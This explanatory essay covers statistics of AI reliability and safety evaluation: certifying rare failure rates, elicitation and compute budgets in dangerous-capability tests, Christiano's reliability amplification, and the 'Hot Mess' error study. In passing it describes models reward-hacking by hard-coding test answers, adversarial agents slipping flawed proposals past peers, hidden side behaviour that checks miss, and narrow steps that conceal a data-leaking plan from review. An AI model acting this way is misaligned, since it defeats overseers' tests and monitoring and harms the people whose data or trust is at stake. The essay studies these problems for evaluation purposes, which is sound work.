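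*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

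The drop is about as large as random slips would produce, since four independent answers that are each right 96 to 98% of the time would all be right 85 to 92% of the time. But fixed weaknesses could also produce it. If each question is asked once, a model that slips at random on 3% of questions will get about 97% of questions and 88% of whole families right, and so will a model that always misses one particular question in every eighth family. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to compare repeated answers to the same question.

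The results also don't give an error rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues excluded any original question that five models all answered correctly in each of four attempts.

### How many clean runs are enough

A perfect score on all 544 questions would still have left room for a failure rate of about 0.55% on similar questions. To see why, suppose a system fails each run with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of N runs without a failure is

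(1 − q)ᴺ

If each run fails independently with probability q, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − q)^N, which equals 5% when q ≈ 3/N. A higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so N clean runs rule out failure rates above about 3/N with 95% confidence. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
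|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A system has to be much better than the target to pass such a test consistently. If it fails a tenth as often as the target allows, it will still have at least one failure in about a quarter of tests that permit none.

System B from the previous section, which votes until one answer leads by 3, fails 1.4% of the time against a target of 2%. Completing 150 runs with no failures would show that it meets the target, but B has only a 12% chance of doing so. A larger test that allows some failures would need about 3,000 runs to give B an 80% chance of passing. At 333 calls per run, confirming even this modest target would take about a million calls.

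Evaluators can measure a long chain's failure rate per step or per run. MAKER's single flawless run of about a million moves shows with 95% confidence that its voting procedure chose a wrong move less than about three times in a million. At three wrong moves in a million, 95% of million-move runs would still fail. Showing with the same confidence that less than 5% of runs fail would take 59 flawless runs, or about 60 million correct steps. Sampling steps separately lets an evaluator run them in parallel, but doesn't reduce how many steps are needed.

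The runs also have to cover enough different tasks. Repeating ten tasks 300 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if the system always fails on one task in a hundred, a random choice of ten tasks has a 90% chance of including none of the tasks it fails.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about future runs than it may seem. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees N clean runs, should give the next N only about a one-half chance of all being clean. To be 99% sure that the next 1,000 runs will all be clean, they would first need to see about 99,000 clean runs.

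### Why testing can't certify very high reliability

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits long before evaluators of AI did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it could still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

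*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A precise estimate of the failure rate would require more than one failure.

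Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Repairs have diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures usually show up first. In one command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

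They added that test results apply only to conditions like those tested, and that any repair may introduce a new fault. By the same reasoning, a harness's failure-free record with one model doesn't carry over to the same harness with a new model. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how difficult this is to show by statistical testing.

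Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 months. Many AI tasks are closer to this case than to flight control. An evaluator can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once, and one failure in a million tasks is a much looser target than one in a billion hours.

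Three million runs at 333 calls each would take about a billion calls, which a large company could conceivably pay for. Finding three million realistic tasks with known answers may be harder. Butler and Finelli make a similar point about ordinary software, where deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

### Measuring the parts and computing the whole

An approach that takes less computation is to measure how often single steps go wrong and calculate from that how often the whole procedure will fail, as Meyerson and colleagues did when they planned MAKER's run. A few thousand samples are enough to roughly estimate a step error rate of 0.1%. Putting that estimate into the voting formula gives a failure rate that would take millions of runs to measure directly.

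The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which the same small sample can't establish. For example, an evaluator might run 10,000 steps twice each, find an error rate of 0.1%, and never see both attempts at a step fail, yet still not know whether the errors are independent.

| Basis for the estimate | Double errors in a million steps |
|---|---|
| Assuming independent errors | 1 |
| Upper limit from the sample alone, at 95% confidence | 300 |

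The 3/N rule again gives the upper limit. With no double errors in 10,000 steps, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The sample is consistent with a harness that makes one double error in a million steps and with one that makes hundreds. If the true rate were 100 in a million, a sample of this size would contain no double errors 37% of the time.

The evaluator could save calls by repeating only the steps where the first attempt was wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, there would be about ten such steps. If the second attempt is right on all ten, up to about 26% of errors could still repeat. Since 26% of 0.1% is nearly 3 in 10,000, the upper limit on the rate of repeated errors is again about that high. This takes about half as many calls as running every step twice, but gives almost the same limit. To lower the limit, the evaluator has to find more first errors by testing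 more steps.

Butler and Finelli raised this objection to programs that vote. They argue that neither experiments nor expert judgment can justify assuming that the versions fail independently at the reliability that aircraft require. To show directly that two versions almost never fail together, engineers would have to test them for about as long as they would need to test the whole system.

Calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts is still useful for choosing a design. For example, it can show that a lead of two votes will be too small before anyone starts a long run. But a claim that the finished system fails once in a million runs is only as strong as the evidence that errors are independent, and the correlated errors described earlier are a reason to expect a failure rate higher than the calculated one.

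### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Evaluators can also extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a model is to do something harmful when it receives many more requests than its developers tested. They measured each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer would show the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether the behaviour occurred.

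They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes a power law,

−log Q(n) = C·n⁻ᵇ

and fits C and b to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In the hypothetical example below, each tenfold increase in queries reduces −log Q(n) by a third.

| Number of queries | Highest expected elicitation probability | Basis |
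|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have shown nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, they came that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest probabilities.

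Some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The researchers tested the method only on forecasts up to about three orders of magnitude beyond their test data, because checking longer forecasts would have taken millions of queries or more. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but in practice attackers change their requests when a model refuses, and users find new uses for the model. Each forecast also uses only ten data points, so a different sample of queries can change it considerably.

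The same idea might help evaluate voting procedures, although Jones and colleagues didn't test it on step errors. To predict how many steps voting can't fix, an evaluator could estimate the error probability at each of 1,000 sampled steps and forecast how many in a million would exceed 50%. When Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a given probability of producing a harmful answer, they were typically off by a factor of six or seven.

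However, a smooth trend could miss the steps that matter most, such as the few Checkers Jumping moves that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong. If the sample contained none of these moves, its ten highest error probabilities would not show that they exist.

Later methods measure rare failures more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*. The researchers alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much less likely it is in the original. For example, if 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely in the original, about 1 in 10,000 of the original's answers is harmful. The paper estimates probabilities this small from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no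 harmful answers.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates the probability of particular rare events by searching a model's internal activations. Someone first has to choose which event to look for, so its estimates complement the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

Importance sampling likewise has to start from a specific query, so it can't reveal which queries are dangerous. It also depends on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally makes a mistake that the altered version almost never makes, 500 samples will probably contain no example of it, and the estimate will be too low.

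## What the distinction changes in safety evaluations

When safety evaluators test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, they need to avoid underestimating the system. A low single-pass score can make a dangerous system look harmless, because a better procedure may raise the score. Evaluators who want assurance that a system will behave well need to avoid overestimating it. A procedure that removes random failures can make the system look safer than it is if the failures that remain are the harmful ones.

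### Low scores in tests for dangerous abilities

In the earlier example of a 100-step task, voting on each step raised the success rate from 0.6% to 98.6%. An evaluator who measured only a single pass would report that the system could not do the task, even though anyone with a suitable harness could use the system to complete it.

Evaluators therefore try to bring out what a model can do with help, which they call *elicitation*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this when it tests frontier models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage a model to split up the task, tools such as a Python interpreter, picking the best of several answers, harnesses that repeatedly refine an answer, and groups of copies that criticise one another. AISI cites research finding that elicitation improves performance about as much as 5 to 20 times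 more training compute would. Most of these techniques are procedures or parts of procedures, so a well-elicited score is close to a score with a supplied procedure.

METR's guidance on elicitation sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. If an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, METR treats this as a flaw in the setup, because a reminder or a little training would probably fix it. The evaluator should correct the flaw and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. METR considers misunderstanding a difficult technical concept a real limitation, which evaluators should try to fix on practice tasks but not in the final test. An agent that runs out of budget because it checks every step too carefully falls in between, since a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. METR offered these categories as informed guesses and had not tested them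 experimentally.

Under these rules, an agent that lacks only the habit of checking gets credit for the ability. The rules are less clear about whether an agent gets credit if someone else has to design the whole procedure for it.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how much budgets matter. They gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's budget gain, which is in the benchmark's own points.

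| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

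The FrontierMath result is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little with larger budgets, partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them.

In half the runs, the harness gave the model feedback on whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was right, even when the model got no feedback. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

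Whether any-answer scoring is fair depends on the danger being evaluated. Someone attacking a computer can see whether an attempt worked, so one success in many tries may be enough. Someone following medical or chemical advice may have no way to tell whether an answer is right, in which case the score should count only the answer the system would put forward.

Budgets also change estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the frontier's 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. No model could complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents'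 Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on a 32-step and a 7-step attack rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, with no sign of levelling off. If performance is still rising when a test ends, the final score is a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Safety margins

No evaluator can try every harness, so a safety framework may also call for a margin between the measured ability and the dangerous level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 2026, requires regular Risk Reports that include the results of capability tests. Its list of required contents doesn't set a number of attempts, a token budget or a margin. But the policy allows an early argument that a model won't carry out catastrophic sabotage to rest heavily on what the model can't do. The strength of such an argument depends on how thoroughly the testers tried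 to find out what the model can do.

An earlier version of the policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer". In an October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. Some tests also left out basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought these gaps were unlikely to have led it to underestimate its models substantially. But if elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute, leaving it out could use up most or all of a sixfold margin.

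Thorough elicitation doesn't guarantee an upper limit either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a model may do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. Similarly, a system may score lower with a procedure people designed for it than with one it builds itself.

### Tasks that allow no second try

Error correction works only if the system can detect mistakes and try again. AISI found that extra compute helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code, and helped little where feedback was weak. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, splitting a budget across separate attempts worked best on question-answering and worst on tasks with a persistent environment, such as a file system.

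Suppose a harmful task has 20 steps and the system does each one correctly 90% of the time.

| Conditions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt at the whole task | 12% |
| Ten attempts, failures cost nothing | 73% |
| Ten attempts, each failure has a 30% chance of ending the project | 31% |
| Perfect check and free retries at every step | Close to 100% |

Many physical tasks resemble the third row, because a failed attempt can use up scarce materials, take weeks or attract attention. Some are worse because a mistake may not show until the end. A harness therefore may not raise every low score to nearly 100%. But most physical projects also involve planning and calculation, which a system can check and repeat on a computer. Evaluators need to identify which steps allow this and test the others with one attempt each. Even when a task is hard to complete, a failed attempt may do harm.

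### Reliability amplification

Repetition might also help make a system trustworthy. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a scheme for this called *reliability amplification*. His larger plan for building trustworthy AI alternates it with *capability amplification*, in which many copies of a weak but trustworthy agent work together as a stronger one. Combining copies creates more chances for failure. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of behaving badly and any of them can spoil the result, the group fails almost 10% of the time. Reliability amplification aims to bring that failure rate back down.

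The scheme assumes that each agent is either benign, meaning it behaves acceptably on every input, or, with probability ε, an adversary. The procedure draws three agents, lets them discuss a decision and asks each to propose an action. Each agent then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random from those with the most votes.

If ε is 1%, exactly one of the three agents is an adversary 2.9% of the time, and two or more are adversaries only 0.03% of the time. With one adversary, choosing among the three proposals at random would pick the bad one a third of the time, which leaves the overall failure rate at 1%. Any improvement depends on the two benign agents recognising a bad proposal.

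| How often a lone adversary's proposal wins | Failure rate with three agents | Agents needed for one failure in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One time in three | 1% | No number is enough |
| One time in ten | 0.32% | 6,561 |
| Never | 0.03% | 9 |

The last column assumes that each further round combines three groups from the previous round, and that the groups' ability to spot bad proposals stays the same.

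This differs from a plain majority vote, which relies on right answers matching, because a decision may have many acceptable answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, there may be no way to get the failure rate below 1%.

A series of decisions is harder still. Three benign agents may each have a different plan, and choosing one agent's first move commits the group to a plan the others don't know. If that agent later fails, the others can't carry on, so the group has to develop a shared plan that any member could continue.

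The agents also need similar abilities. An adversary much cleverer than the others could propose actions with flaws that they wouldn't notice.

Discussion takes time away from the task, so the scheme gives up some capability in exchange for reliability. Suppose a round of it makes failures R times rarer and costs Δ in capability, while a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ and makes failures R′ times more common. Alternating the two can improve both only if

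Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, if R′ is 10 and R is 3.3, each step up in capability has to make up for about two rounds of repair. Christiano thought it plausible but not certain that some method would meet this condition.

### Inputs that cause failure every time

The scheme helps when failure depends on which agent the procedure draws, but not when it depends on the input, because copies that usually fail on an input will outvote the few that don't. An attacker who finds such an input can use it repeatedly, so a tiny share of bad inputs may do more harm than the average failure rate suggests.

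Christiano treats this as a separate problem, *security amplification*: using a system that behaves well on most inputs to build one that fails on fewer inputs. One possible approach is to start with agents that receive only very short inputs, too short to contain anything that would cause a failure, and combine them to handle longer ones. This works only if the combined system keeps the good behaviour of its parts.

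Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, doubts that a large group of agents would act morally just because its members are moral. The group may work out something that no member understands. He compares the members to moral people who operate the parts of a computer by hand. Their morality has no effect on what the program does, because none of them knows what the program is for. He also asked how agents that exist for a day, and can learn only algebra in that time, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks except by blindly operating a larger machine.

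Christiano replied that the plan didn't assume aligned parts make an aligned whole. In Christiano's view, misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. The plan was to start with agents free of these pressures and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could unknowingly carry out a harmful search, and that the method would fail if they did. The two disagreed mainly about whether difficult thinking can be divided into parts that small agents understand. Christiano hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

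Later experiments, such as those with GPT-5.2, show that models can split tasks in some subjects but not in others. These experiments measured whether answers were correct, so they provide little evidence about whether good intentions remain when a task is split.

Yudkowsky raised another objection that applies to checkers in general. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Christiano hoped that a more capable overseer with access to an agent's internal workings could detect such extra behavior, and that other methods could find the situations in which an agent was likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard. Repeating a test that checks only for the requested result wouldn't solve either.

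### Random and consistent errors in the "Hot Mess" study

How much repetition can do for safety depends partly on whether failures vary from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

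They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about risky attitudes such as a wish to survive. They also trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy.

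Errors from larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those from smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on hard questions was noisy.

To test the effect of repetition, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a science benchmark, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging 32 answers cuts the error from 0.2 to 0.045. If bias² is 0.16 and variance is 0.04, the error falls only to 0.161.

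Unlike an average, a vote is correct as long as the right answer is the most common one. The table applies the squared-error version of the measure to four hypothetical questions.

| Right answer | Wrong answers | Variance's share of error | Result of many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | Right |
| 54% | 46% | 54% | Right |
| 35% | 37%, 14%, 14% | 54% | Wrong |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | Wrong |

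The two middle questions have the same error-incoherence, but voting fixes one and makes the other worse. High error-incoherence is therefore a hopeful sign for voting, but it doesn't prove that voting will work.

### Criticism of the study

Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with tiny errors that came almost entirely from variance would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that consistency stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that none of the experiments justifies predictions about superintelligent systems.

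In a reply, the paper's team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency across samples. The abstract now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

Two other posts question the interpretation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices seem defensible than a short one, so the link between length and variance might come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

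These objections barely weaken the result about averaging, which follows from the mathematics and matches the data. They are much stronger against the forecast about future accidents. The tasks had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believed that none involved a seriously mistaken training goal, so the study provides little evidence about how often models will share a wrong aim. The researchers also worry that errors from badly specified goals could come to dominate as models improve.

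Voting among copies of a model would not correct a wrong aim that all the copies share. If training has taught a coding model to make visible tests pass instead of fixing the underlying fault, every copy may propose hard-coding the expected answers. The vote would then be unanimous, and extra votes would make this behaviour more dependable.

### Small steps and harmful plans

Meyerson and colleagues, who built MAKER, argue that dividing work into small, narrow steps makes AI systems safer as well as more accurate. The argument has some merit. A model given only the current position of some disks has little opportunity to pursue its own aims. People can inspect a short input and output more easily than a long transcript, and an occasional bad answer has to win a vote before it affects anything.

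But these advantages apply to individual steps, and the harm may lie in the plan that connects them. Suppose one call lists a company's customers, another formats the list, and a third sends a file to an address. Each call may do its job correctly, although together they leak private data. Narrow steps can even make such a plan harder to notice, since no single call includes enough context to reveal it. In Santos's tax experiment, false records did the most damage where the work was split into the smallest steps.

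In MAKER's run, people supplied the plan, so they could examine it before any model ran. A system that builds its own procedures chooses the steps, decides what information each call receives and writes the checks. Small steps offer much less protection with such a system unless someone separately reviews the plan and the combined result. The safety case for decomposition is therefore strongest for systems that only follow procedures.

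### What a safety report should state

The four-condition test described earlier provides most of what evaluators need to report. They should report three of its scores side by side: those for a single pass, a supplied procedure and a procedure the system builds itself. The table shows hypothetical success rates for three systems on the same dangerous task. The last two rows use the same budget.

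| Condition | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Supplied procedure | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Own procedure | 1% | 3% | 75% |

The systems look identical when tested in a single pass. System B is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who can design or obtain a good procedure, and the danger would spread if someone published one. System C doesn't need a user who can do either. Testers of System A can report that the procedures they tried made little difference, which is a weaker claim than that no procedure would make much difference.

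The most relevant score for assurance comes from testing the procedure that the deployed system will use. A 99% success rate with a supplied procedure means little if users will run the model without it. Claims that failures are very rare also require enough test runs to support them, and the report should list failures that recur on the same input separately from those that vary between runs.

The report also has to give the budget, including the number of attempts and the tokens used in each. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve additional tasks.

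Finally, readers need to know which checkers the system had, how often those checkers accepted wrong results, and whether a real user or attacker would have them. A model that learns from the grader whether each answer is right may score far higher than it would in use, while a model tested without a compiler may score far lower. Publishing these details lets outsiders judge the test, as *model evals for dangerous capabilities* points out. Some details may be dangerous to publish, but an evaluator could withhold a procedure that makes an attack work and still publish the procedure's budget, its checkers and how much it raised the score.
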